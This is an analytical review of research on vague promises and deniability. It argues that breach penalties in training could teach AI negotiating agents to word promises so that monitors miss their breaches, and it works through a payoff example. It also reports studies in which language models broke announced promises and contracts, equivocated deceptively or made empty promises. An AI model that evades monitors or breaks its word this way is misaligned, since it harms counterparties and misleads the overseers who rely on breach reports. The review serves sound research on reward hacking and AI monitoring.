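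Receivers were also too trusting in Thaler and colleagues' experiments. Their guesses about the red ball were 22.7 points higher on average when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Policymakers' estimates were 22% larger when the researcher gained from a large one. Some of the online receivers knew what their sender wanted but still didn't discount the messages enough. These results conflict with the assumption, in Blume and Board's model and in the earlier example of the ten suppliers, that buyers lower their expectations of a vague promise by the right amount. If many buyers are like these receivers, suppliers who plan to deliver late can profit at the expense of buyers as well as careful suppliers.

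But the option to be vague can improve communication. In *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, Wood (2022) ran a game in which the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflicted. When senders could choose between precise and imprecise messages, they were more accurate overall than when they had to be precise, and receivers trusted them more. In Wood's model, this happens because people do not reason perfectly, and the model predicts a larger benefit when some senders are moderately honest.

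Wood's results differed from those of Deversi and colleagues partly because the senders had different alternatives. Wood's senders could send a false precise message, so a vague message might replace a lie. The senders in Deversi and colleagues' Munich study couldn't lie, so a vague message could only replace the exact truth or silence. Similarly, a supplier whose buyer insists on a date may think harder about when it can deliver, or it may name a date it doesn't intend to meet.

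### Keeping a promise when there is an excuse

In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, Grubiak (2025) studied promises directly. Students at the University of East Anglia were paired, and each chose either to keep £10 and leave the other with nothing or to give both of them £6. Only one decision in each pair would count. Before choosing, some pairs could exchange ready-made promises to "do my best to implement Option B", the equal split. The student who wrote first could promise this only on condition that the other did too. In 42 of the 56 pairs that could exchange promises, both students promised.

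To earn the right to choose, each student had to count the ones in 15 small grids of zeros and ones. In half of the treatments they had five minutes, which was plenty. In the others, they knew that the computer could stop them at any moment during the five minutes and choose one of the two options at random. A student could then take the £10 without the other person knowing whether the student or the computer had made the choice.

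Among students who had exchanged promises and finished the task, 8 of 33 (24%) broke their promise when they had no excuse, compared with 23 of 45 (51%) when they had one. The ready-made messages were the same in both treatments, and no student knew when promising whether there would be an excuse. "Do my best" was a hedge in both treatments, but it was useful only to students who could plausibly claim that the computer had stopped them. The deniability therefore came from conduct that the other person could not observe.

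These results support the critics' view that some people keep their word mainly because others will know if they don't. But almost half of those who could have hidden a broken promise kept it anyway. Among students with an excuse, the opportunity to exchange promises also raised the share who chose the equal split from 19% to 38%. This comparison includes students who declined to promise, so the increase cannot be explained by generous people being more likely to make promises.

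Grubiak also checked whether students who felt bound by a promise worked slowly, hoping that the computer would take over and choose the £10. Students did not know that the computer rarely stopped anyone early, so delaying could have seemed worthwhile. Yet those who could exchange promises took 103 seconds on average to finish, compared with 102 for those who could not. A control group with no partner, and so nothing to feel guilty about, took 111. Grubiak found no sign that people deceived themselves to escape a promise.

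People also keep promises outside the laboratory when there is no punishment for breaking them. In *Promises on the go*, 63% of people who had promised to return at least half of a €4 payment did so, while 22% of a control group returned money when they were free to choose. In a second experiment, people agreed to put a stamp on a postcard and mail it back anonymously within a week. The return rate was 54% among those who had used the word "promise" and 52% among those who had not. The word apparently added little to an agreement that was already clear about what to do and when.

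People may feel more bound by words they have chosen themselves. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free messages in a trust game with a single bare promise that people could send or not, and this improved cooperation much less. Experiments with ready-made wording, including Grubiak's, may therefore underestimate how strongly people feel bound by a promise in their own words.

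### Choosing how precisely to promise

Most of these experiments on vagueness concern reports of fact or proposals for a deal, and Grubiak's students could not choose how exact their promises were. This is the main gap in the evidence. A manager with one star cannot create another, so the only safe choices in a report are the truth and a deniable lie, but a supplier that expects a check can make an exact promise and keep it. Monitoring might therefore improve what suppliers do more than it changes what they say.

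*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to filling this gap. It uses data from a television game show in which two contestants talk before playing a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The contestants chose their own words and played for a great deal of money. The paper classifies each statement about cooperating as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. "I will share the money" would be explicit and unconditional, "I'll share if you do" would be conditional, and "I'm not a greedy person" would be implicit.

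Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to cooperate. Turmunkh and colleagues propose that people who plan to betray their partner prefer statements that they can later interpret as true. If so, a careful listener can learn something from a hedge before anyone has acted, although some of those who hedged may have been undecided. All the contestants were on television, so there was no unwatched group to compare them with, and the result doesn't show that being watched made their commitments vaguer.

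Some people choose vague commitments for good reasons. In *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, Yu and Thompson had participants choose between specific and vague joint plans. "You take the bedrooms, I'll do the kitchen" divides the cleaning well in an ordinary house but badly in one with twelve bedrooms, where "Let's share the load" leaves both people free to adjust. Participants chose vague plans selectively, when this flexibility was worth more than the certainty of a bad plan, and neither person stood to gain by misleading the other.

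None of these experiments both lets people choose how precisely to promise and varies whether someone will check what they do. An experiment that did both could let suppliers choose between promising "500 units by Friday" and "reasonable efforts", and monitor only some of them. Some suppliers would have unreliable carriers, and others would have a chance to sell to a higher bidder. If the critics are right, suppliers with a higher bidder should choose "reasonable efforts" more often when monitored, even when their carriers are perfectly reliable. Suppliers with unreliable carriers might make the same switch only to avoid penalties for delays they could not prevent.

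## Why penalties for breach could teach AI agents to promise vaguely

In Tergiman and Villeval's card game, managers with fixed partners told more deniable lies as they gained experience. Before deployment, an AI agent can practice negotiating far more times than those managers did. If its developers penalize it for each broken promise they detect, it could learn to keep its promises, or to make promises that nobody can show it has broken. The second possibility is a prediction based on how training works, not an experimental finding.

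### How training could reward vague wording

Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For a negotiating agent, the obvious score is the value of the deals it makes.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf. In 48% of the 13,755 agreements they reached, the agent had accepted terms worse than the user's limit, exceeded its authority or disclosed confidential information. A score based only on whether agents reach agreement would have counted all of these as successes. Those agents wronged their own users rather than the counterparty, but the same score would also count a deal as a success if an agent took a buyer's money and delivered late.

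A developer might therefore add a monitor and subtract a penalty for each breach it reports:

score = value of the deal − penalty × number of breaches reported.

The agent can raise its score by keeping its promises, as the developer wants, or by making promises whose breach the monitor can't flag. A supplying agent that delivers on Monday loses points if it promised "500 units by 17:00 on Friday", but probably doesn't if it promised "reasonable efforts to deliver promptly". If the vague promise earns most of the money that the exact one would have, training will make the vague wording more frequent.

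An agent's wording varies from one practice negotiation to the next, and training reinforces whatever wording came before a high score. The agent can therefore learn to promise vaguely without intending to deceive or even knowing that a monitor exists. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take the same view of trained agents in general. Their model requires only that an agent behave as if it were maximizing a certain quantity, a standard economists have long applied to people and firms.

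Training can also spread behaviour that is rare at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. The worst answer has a true quality of 0.4 and appears only 2% of the time. The best has a true quality of 0.9, but a flawed scoring method rates it 0.62 and the worst 0.64, so training that pushes hard for a high score ends up favouring the worst. Suppose that 2% of an agent's promises are vague ones that it then breaks, and that each round of training raises the odds of this behaviour by half. After ten rounds, about 54% of the agent's promises would be of this kind. However, training could not reinforce the behaviour if the agent never tried it.

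### A worked example

The following figures are invented for illustration. A clear promise earns the agent 10 points in trust from the counterparty, and a vague one earns 8. Breaking either kind gains the agent another 4 points, for example because it can sell the stock to a higher bidder. "Breaking" a vague promise means doing less than the counterparty reasonably expected. The monitor detects 90% of broken clear promises and 10% of broken vague ones.

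| What the agent does | No penalty | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear promise and keeps it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Makes a clear promise and breaks it | 14 | 5 | −8.5 |
| Makes a vague promise and keeps it | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Makes a vague promise and breaks it | 12 | 11 | 9.5 |

With no penalty, the agent does best by making a clear promise and breaking it. With a penalty of 10, it loses 9 points on average for breaking a clear promise but only 1 for breaking a vague one. It then does best by making a vague promise and breaking it, which earns 11 points, so the penalty makes the agent's promises vaguer but doesn't make it keep them.

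The developer may not notice. Over 100 deals, the monitor reports 10 breaches instead of 90, even though the agent broke its promise in all 100. Anyone who judges the penalty by those reports will think it has nearly solved the problem.

Vague promises become the better way to cheat once the penalty passes 2.5, and cheating remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches 20. The upper limit comes from comparing a broken vague promise with a kept clear one. Let *C* and *V* be the trust that clear and vague promises earn, *G* the gain from breaking a promise, and *d* the chance that the monitor detects a broken vague promise. Keeping a clear promise is better if the penalty is greater than

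(*V* + *G* − *C*)/*d* = (8 + 4 − 10)/0.1 = 20.

The required penalty is high because *d* is low. If the monitor detected 20% of broken vague promises instead of 10%, a penalty just above 10 would be enough. Giving vague promises less trust would also help. If they earned only 6, breaking one would be worth 9 at a penalty of 10, and the agent would do better to make a clear promise and keep it.

Legal scholars describe similar behaviour in people. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that when several ways of underpaying tax carry the same penalty, rational taxpayers choose the ones the government is least likely to find, and that many real taxpayers do this. In a model by Stanley (1995), raising a sanction within a certain range can increase crime, so deterrence may require a sanction above that range. The effect is milder in the worked example, where raising the penalty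 between 2.5 and 20 changes how the agent cheats but not how often. Sanchirico, in *Detection Avoidance*, complains that the theory of law enforcement largely ignores what offenders do to avoid getting caught.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument combines ideas from two fields. One is cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with each other and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that two agents may fail to cooperate even if they understand each other perfectly, because neither can make a promise that the other has reason to believe. It lists penalties for non-compliance as one remedy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes the penalty in its definition of commitment, which says that an agent commits itself when going back on its word would be impossible or would leave it much worse off.

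Much of this research uses commitments with definite content. For example, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu and Subramanian, 2025) introduces games in which agents learn to commit to their own proposed plans, and these agents earned more than those trained with comparable methods. When agents make promises in ordinary language, the expected penalty for breaking one depends on what the monitor can prove. In the worked example, where the full penalty is 10, the expected penalty is 9 for a clear promise and 1 for a vague one. The vague promise is barely a commitment under the *Multi-Agent Risks* definition, yet the counterparty trusts it 80% as much as the clear one.

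The other field studies what happens when a system optimizes an imperfect measure. Its best-known principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective from the proxy, the substitute that training rewards. Reward hacking occurs when training favours outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. In the worked example, the true objective includes every broken promise, while the proxy includes only those the monitor reports. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites earlier research finding that the gap between proxy and true objective widens as optimization gets stronger, and that it results from the proxy, not from any intention of the agent.

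Wang and Huang put this idea into a model based on economists' work on employees who neglect tasks that their employers can't measure. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. Let *w* be how much the designer values a quality and *r* how much the evaluation rewards it. The agent gives that quality the weight

*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − *λ*)*w* if it doesn't.

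Here *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose the designer cares equally about avoiding reportable breaches and giving buyers what they were led to expect, but the evaluation measures only the first. If *w* and *r* are both 1 and *λ* is 1/2, the agent puts a weight of 1 on avoiding reportable breaches and 1/2 on satisfying buyers. If performance on each grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the first and 20% on the second, while the designer would want an even split.

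Wang and Huang's conclusion that such distortion is inevitable follows almost directly from their assumption that evaluation adds weight only to what it measures. The distortion is small when *λ* is small. They propose estimating *λ* by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation, which would be a useful test for a negotiating agent.

Their model leaves out agents that word their own promises. The designer usually decides what an evaluation measures, but such an agent helps write the rule that the monitor will apply to it. Before it has done anything wrong, it can therefore make its later conduct harder to measure.

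### Counterparties that distrust vague promises

Counterparties could prevent this by paying less for vague promises. *Multi-Agent Risks* mentions "unravelling" arguments, which economists developed in the early 1980s to explain why people volunteer information. By the same reasoning, once the most reliable of the ten suppliers in the earlier example have switched to exact promises, the next most reliable have reason to follow, and so on until only the worst still say "reasonable efforts".

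*Multi-Agent Risks* describes research by Wang and Wellman in which trading agents used spoofing, placing misleading orders to move prices. As detectors improved, spoofers could adapt to evade them, but their orders then misled the market less. Similarly, a promise vague enough to get past a monitor may also be too vague to persuade a buyer.

But the discount has to be large enough. With a penalty of 10, buyers would have to discount the vague promise by more than 3 points, to less than 7. Many participants in experiments by Deversi and colleagues and by Thaler and colleagues trusted imprecise messages too much. AI buyers might be more suspicious, but *Multi-Agent Risks* notes that differences in size and training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another. Unravelling can also stall if the penalty for missing an exact date is too high, as happened with the ten suppliers.

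The counterparties an agent meets in training matter most. If the developer uses a simple program that values a promise of "reasonable efforts" almost as highly as a firm one, the agent will learn to promise vaguely. Real buyers may trust vague promises less, but their distrust will change the agent's habit only if the developer trains it on those later deals.

### Customers who come back

A buyer can take its business elsewhere without proving a breach. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes reputation as a valuable asset that an agent can put up as collateral for its good behaviour. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that agents who talk repeatedly over a long period can update their beliefs about who is reliable. An agent that keeps breaking vague promises might therefore run out of customers even if the monitor never reports it.

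In the worked example, this threat is very effective. With a penalty of 10, the agent gains only 1 point per deal by breaking a vague promise instead of keeping a clear one. Suppose the buyer leaves for good with probability *s* each time the agent does this, and let *δ* again be the value today of a point in the next deal. If the buyer leaves, the agent loses 10 points in every later deal, which are worth 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. If *δ* is 0.9, that loss is 90 points, so the agent should keep its promises if *s* is more than about 1%. Even if *δ* is 0.5, *s* needs to be just over 10%.

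But the lost business affects training only if it affects the score. Many training tasks end after a single negotiation. If the next one begins with a counterparty that knows nothing about the last, *δ* is zero in training, however many repeat customers the agent will have once it is in use. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants its Claude models to have, argues that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to care about Claude's reputation, but a developer who scores one deal at a time doesn't train the agent to protect its own.

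The counterparties also have to remember and use past deals. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of AI agents negotiated over shared resources for four rounds, and in some games one agent lost its memory after each round. In those games, GPT-5 Mini reached the best joint result 6.3 percentage points less often and Qwen 3.5 Flash 7.7 points less often, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better with a shared history than without one. The experiment tested how well agents coordinate plans, not whether they catch opportunists, but it suggests that agents given a record of past deals won't necessarily use it well.

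### Models trained to be honest

Developers usually build a negotiating agent from a general-purpose model that has already had some training in honesty. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to avoid lies and also false impressions created through technically true statements or misleading implications. It counts "giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" as a violation of honesty norms. A negotiating agent that reliably followed these principles would not write "reasonable efforts" while planning to sell to someone else.

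Honesty training would solve the problem in the worked example only if it made the agent give up the 1 extra point it can earn by breaking a vague promise. That is a small loss, but the agent's honesty would also have to survive further training in which the less honest wording keeps scoring higher. Anthropic's document states the company's aims, and is not evidence that its models stay honest under such training.

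Other kinds of training can make a model less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared small language models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users immediately. An AI judge looked for "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "may help in some cases". In a set of online shopping conversations, these became 26.8% more common after the training. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues told larger assistants, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use of weasel words rose by 13.9%.

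The shopping results don't show that the models learned to hide behind vague wording. Weasel words led people to make slightly worse choices before the training but had no measurable effect on their choices afterwards. False definite claims increased far more than vague ones. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature the user wanted, it said the product did have it 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. The worked example would lead us to expect this, because the training rewarded satisfied users and had no monitor that penalized false claims. Without a penalty, the agent in that example also does best by making a clear, attractive claim that is false. Testing the prediction would require adding a penalty for detected falsehoods and seeing whether the models became vaguer. The assistants were also giving advice about products, not making promises about their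 own conduct.

### Agents that don't know whether they can deliver

Some vague promises are honest. Suppose an agent intends to deliver on Friday, but its carrier fails with probability *q*. The agent gains nothing from a failure, and the monitor can't tell it from deliberate cheating. With a penalty of 10, a clear promise is worth 10 − 9*q* to the agent and a vague one 8 − *q*. The agent does better with the vague promise if its carrier fails more than a quarter of the time.

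Raising the penalty to deter dishonest agents makes this worse. At a penalty of 20, where cheating is no longer worthwhile, a clear promise is worth 10 − 18*q* and a vague one 8 − 2*q*, so even an agent whose carrier fails one time in seven will avoid naming a date. If most of the agents using vague wording are then honest, buyers have reason to trust it more, which makes it attractive to cheats again. If the value of a vague promise rose from 8 to 9, deterring cheats would take a penalty of 30.

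An honest agent could instead state its chance of delivering by Friday, like the supplier that put it at about 70%. Anthropic's document similarly asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. But an agent will learn to state its chances honestly only if the monitor can score probabilities over many deals. A monitor that treats every late delivery as a breach would punish the agent for its honesty. If the monitor ignored percentages, dishonest agents could use them as another way to avoid being specific.

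The developer could also penalize vague wording. If the penalty for breach is 10, taking 2 points off for every vague promise would make breaking one worth 9 instead of 11, so a dishonest agent would do better to make a clear promise and keep it. But this requires a monitor that can recognize vagueness reliably, and it affects honest agents too. An agent whose carrier fails 30% of the time would have scored 7.7 with a vague promise and 7.3 with a clear one. The deduction lowers the vague promise to 5.7, so the agent makes the clear promise instead and names a date that it will miss in three deals out of ten.

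Dishonest agents may also find other ways to avoid detection. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* analyses offenders who can avoid punishment in several ways, some of which the law can't forbid, such as never creating incriminating evidence. It finds that deterring some of these methods doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall. A supplying agent that loses points for saying "promptly" could promise exactly 500 units without giving a date, or promise Friday delivery on a condition that only it can check.

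## What is known about promises made by AI agents

The training argument assumes that AI agents break clear promises when they benefit from doing so, that they sometimes speak vaguely, and that monitors overlook breaches of vague promises. It predicts that a penalty for breach will make vague promises more common. Researchers have some evidence on each assumption but apparently none on the prediction.

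### Breaking clear promises

In the worked example, an agent that faces no penalty does best by making a clear promise and breaking it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested how readily real models do this. They gave nine language models scenarios from six standard games. In each scenario, they told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice, which the others would not see.

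In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If all five say they will order the cheap dish and then do so, each comes out $3 ahead. If one of them orders the expensive dish instead, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others only $1.80 each.

The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, averaged over all the games. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 68.2%, and the small model Qwen3-30B least often, at 29.4%.

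That average includes many departures that hurt nobody. In another game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go. If all five have announced that they will go, each would lose $5, and a player who stays at home avoids that loss. Shi and colleagues therefore separated the cases. Models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm it. The second figure is the better guide to how often a model might exploit a buyer.

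The models seldom mentioned that they were breaking a promise. GPT-5.1 graded the reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model departed from its announced action. The scale ran from 1, where the model does not mention its announcement, to 5, where it reasons strategically, such as by noting that nobody will see its choice. For most models, most departures received low grades. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly optimizing their payoffs without reflection, although they accept that a model may consider things it doesn't write down. The training argument doesn't depend on models being aware that they are breaking a promise.

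The experimenters in these games assigned the models exact announcements. The results therefore show that models are willing to break clear promises, but not whether they would choose to make vague ones. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That is uncertain, because people in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game cooperated much less after ready-made promises than after messages they had written themselves. The prompts also told the models to maximize their payout, and no one penalized them for inconsistency.

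Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, used newer models and longer agreements. In their 11-week catering scenario, the customer pays in some weeks and the supplier delivers dishes in others. To study how models carried out agreements separately from how they negotiated them, they gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol ready-made contracts and paired each model with a program that complied for as long as the model did.

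The models were the first to break the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90% as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the food. This earned it only about 6% more than a program that kept its contracts. Breaches were about as common when a contract could be met 95% of the time as when it could be met 55% of the time, so difficulty does not explain them. A preliminary analysis, aided by a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate. These models seem more aware of what they were doing than the ones in the announcement games, but the two studies measured awareness differently.

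When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or that the parties would deal with each other again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. This is evidence that agents can respond to something close to a penalty by keeping their word. But the contracts were already written, so the models could not loosen the terms instead.

In another part of the study, the models wrote their own contracts and had to state prices, quantities and schedules explicitly. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Ingredient prices could change and food could spoil, but without prompting the models never specified what would happen if the supplier fell short. Even if both parties tried, they could fully meet these contracts only about 90% of the time on average. A supplier facing a penalty for breach would therefore have an honest reason to hedge such a promise.

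### Vague speech in a game of hidden roles

Training can only reinforce vague promises if agents sometimes make them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found plenty of vague speech in a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and one or more are secretly impostors trying to eliminate them. Players meet to discuss whom they suspect, then vote on whether to eject someone.

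Milkowski and Weninger had copies of one model, Llama 3.2, play 1,100 games. They used a second model, Gemini, to sort deceptive remarks into three types: falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts), and equivocation (misleading with vague or noncommittal language). Their example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive remarks and falsification only 2.2%.

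Games with more ejections also had more equivocation, with a correlation of about 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to players becoming more evasive as danger and suspicion grow. But longer games allow more ejections and more talk of every kind, which could explain some of the correlation. Equivocation did not help predict which side won.

It is also unclear how much of this speech was meant to mislead. Gemini labelled the remarks of both crewmates and impostors, and a crewmate who "didn't really see what happened" may be telling the truth. About 98% of remarks were suggestions or instructions, such as proposing that everyone check a certain room, and equivocation was most common in games with a high share of such remarks. Some remarks may therefore have been labelled as equivocation because they were generic. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 remarks, but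 the coders also had only the words to judge by.

This bears on the training argument because it is evidence that a model can produce a lot of evasive speech without anyone penalizing it for broken promises. Promises made up well under 1% of remarks in the game. Unlike a supplier that is evasive about what it will do, an impostor is evasive about where it has been.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest, in line with the training argument, that developers' safety training penalizes outright falsehoods but tolerates or even rewards vague and incomplete answers. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it includes no version of Llama 3.2 without that training. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants mostly became more willing to make false definite claims, but nobody penalized them for it, so both results could fit the explanation. The results could also differ because the models and tasks did.

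### Hedged promises in a monitor's records

The worked example assumes that a monitor catches 90% of broken clear promises but only 10% of broken vague ones. Nobody has measured these rates for AI agents, but the labelling rules in the negotiation experiment by Yao and colleagues show how such a gap can arise.

In that experiment, two agents exchange messages about a shared pool of resources and then decide separately what to buy. If they ask for more of anything than the pool contains, both get nothing for that round. A language model then read the transcripts and marked each round in which an agent abandoned an agreement. Its instructions defined this as publicly committing to something specific enough for the partner to rely on, and then doing something materially different without warning.

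The instructions excluded vague intentions and hedged possibilities, such as "I might take wood", but counted "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone". Suppose the pool holds ten units of wood. An agent says one of the following and then buys six units, while its partner, expecting to have most of the wood to itself, buys five.

| What the agent says | What it buys | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
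| "I'll take 4 stone and no wood" | 4 stone, 6 wood | Both get nothing | Agreement abandoned |
| "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" | 6 wood | Both get nothing | Agreement abandoned |
| "I might stick to stone" | 6 wood | Both get nothing | None |

The exclusion is sensible because an agent that is thinking aloud has not promised anything, and counting every change of mind as a breach would discourage agents from exploring options together. Yao and colleagues also used the labels only to help explain why negotiations failed, not to train or penalize any agent.

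The judge marked abandoned agreements in 17.1% of rounds, and in 41.7% of rounds where the agents asked for too much. If a developer subtracted points for each abandoned agreement the judge marked, an agent could bring its own rate close to zero by writing "might" instead of "will", without changing anything it buys. Whether this would benefit the agent depends on how its partner reacts. A partner that reads "might" may leave itself a margin, in which case the hedge misleads it less.

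The label can't be used to count how often agents hedged and then acted otherwise, because the judge left those rounds unmarked. Yao and colleagues have released the transcripts, so someone could count these rounds, but they would have to make a judgement about each hedge. The present rule already requires some judgement. On 40 rounds that people had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them on this label was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Monitors may also treat vague messages more leniently when they do act on them. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), monitors punished vague messages between models less than direct ones.

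Many of the abandoned agreements seem to have been forgotten rather than deliberately broken. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed taking two stone and eight wood, and GPT-5 Mini accepted. When it was time to buy, Sonnet worked out a new purchase from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the split it had just proposed. It guessed what its partner would take and decided on two stone and all ten wood. A penalty for breach might teach such an agent to check what it had promised, but it might also teach it to make vaguer promises, since either change would reduce the number of breaches reported.

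### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if the agent has no tool or other means of carrying it out. For example, a chatbot might reply "I'll remind you at 9 am" when it has no scheduler and runs only when the user writes to it. An empty promise can still be clearly worded, as this one is, with both the act and the hour stated.

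Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests that invite a promise, such as asking for a reminder to pay the rent. With no tools and no information about how they were running, four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies, mostly by making empty promises and otherwise by falsely claiming to have already done something. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in 4.4% of replies. In 81.6% of replies, it openly declined or told users how to get what they wanted another way.

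GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It tended to classify as empty promises some replies that human annotators considered honest. Tang and colleagues calculate that the small models' failure rate would still be at least 31.5% if every such disagreement were resolved in the models' favour.

A promise an agent cannot keep can mislead the listener as much as one worded to let the agent escape. A chatbot that promises a reminder it cannot send has usually misjudged its own abilities, and its wording leaves it no way out. An inspector can identify this kind of empty promise immediately by comparing it with the agent's tools. A supplier that writes "reasonable efforts" while planning to sell to a higher bidder is able to deliver on time but has chosen words that let it do otherwise. Recognizing this evasion requires knowing what the supplier planned or watching what it does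 over many deals.

Tang and colleagues gave the small models a scheduler, so they could keep a promise to send a reminder. The models still sometimes promised a reminder and never set it. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler, excluding replies in which the model was mainly asking for details such as the time.

A breach monitor would report missed reminders whatever their cause, so a penalty would punish honest mistakes as well as cheating. Tang and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem suggest how agents might react. They told models never to promise a later action that they had not scheduled. With no tools available, this cut the failure rate by 40.6 percentage points, mostly because models openly declined. With a scheduler available, it cut the failure rate by only 4.4 points, and the share of achievable reminders that models refused to set rose by 8.8 points.

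The worked example did not let the agent refuse to promise, but a real agent can avoid every breach by promising nothing. These results come from changing the prompt, and training might have a different effect. Tests of the training argument should still count refusals, because a drop in broken promises could come from agents that have stopped making useful promises.

Giving the models only the facts about their situation was a gentler intervention. When the small models had no tools, their failure rate fell to 25.0%, and they had nothing achievable to refuse. When the models had a scheduler, the same information made no measurable difference.

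### Training with and without a penalty

A search found no study that trains negotiating agents under a penalty for breach and measures how specific their promises become. Training negotiators in other ways can change how they talk. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a medium-sized model rewarded for the economic value of its deals moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion during training and went on to outperform much larger models. The argument that penalties for breach would train agents to make vaguer promises depends on this kind of flexibility, but persuading someone to accept a price is different from making a promise vaguer.

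*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives a practical reason for the gap. If agents negotiate only in free conversation, either a person has to read each conversation to find out what they agreed, or a program has to do it unreliably, so developers can't use the quality of the outcome as a training signal. Developers can avoid this problem by having agents make offers in a structured format, but that leaves little room for vague terms and removes the unreliable reading that would let an agent profit from them.

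A direct test could let a supplying agent negotiate with a buyer and make promises in its own words, while recording everything else exactly. The agent would then learn whether its carrier was running and whether another customer was offering more, and decide what to ship. Two groups of agents would start from the same model and practise with the same buyers. Both would earn the value of each deal, but one would also be penalised for each breach that a monitor reported after reading the messages and the delivery log.

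Training depends partly on chance, so researchers would need to train several agents in each group and compare the groups' averages. Thousands of deals by one agent wouldn't be enough, because an odd habit it picked up early could affect every deal.

Researchers could measure specificity by showing each promise to readers who don't know which group it came from. The readers would mark each delivery on a list, such as 500 units on Monday or 300 on Friday, as permitted, forbidden or unclear. They should mark almost no deliveries as unclear for "500 units by 17:00 on Friday" but many for "reasonable efforts to deliver promptly". Researchers would also need to count the permitted deliveries, because a promise of 500 units with no date would leave little unclear but permit delivery on any day.

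Researchers should measure fulfilment against what the buyer expected, not just the wording, because otherwise a vague promise would look kept. They could ask the buyer, as soon as the deal closes, how many units it expects and when, and compare the answer with the log. They could also check in the simulation whether the supplier could have met that expectation, which would separate bad luck from a choice to sell elsewhere.

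The remaining measure is how much buyers rely on the promise. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents rate each other's reliability after every game, for example by scoring five kinds of behaviour. Such ratings would show whether buyers learn from experience, but they come too late to show whether a buyer believed a particular promise. Letting the buyer order backup parts elsewhere at a higher price before delivery would show this better, because a buyer that trusts a promise of "reasonable efforts" will order few of them.

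| Effect of the penalty | Specificity | Fulfilment | Buyers' reliance | Deals made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their word | Same or higher | Higher | Same or higher | About the same |
| Agents learn to promise vaguely | Lower | Little change | Little change | About the same |
| Agents promise vaguely but buyers notice | Lower | Little change | Lower | Same or fewer |
| Agents avoid promising | Little change | Higher for the promises they make | Same or higher | Fewer |

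Reported breaches could fall in every row, so a developer who looked only at those reports could not tell the outcomes apart.

A test with a single penalty size could also miss the effect, because in the worked example breaking vague promises is the agent's best choice only in a middle range of penalties. Researchers should check how often the model makes vague promises before training. If it almost never does, a null result might mean only that training had nothing to reinforce.

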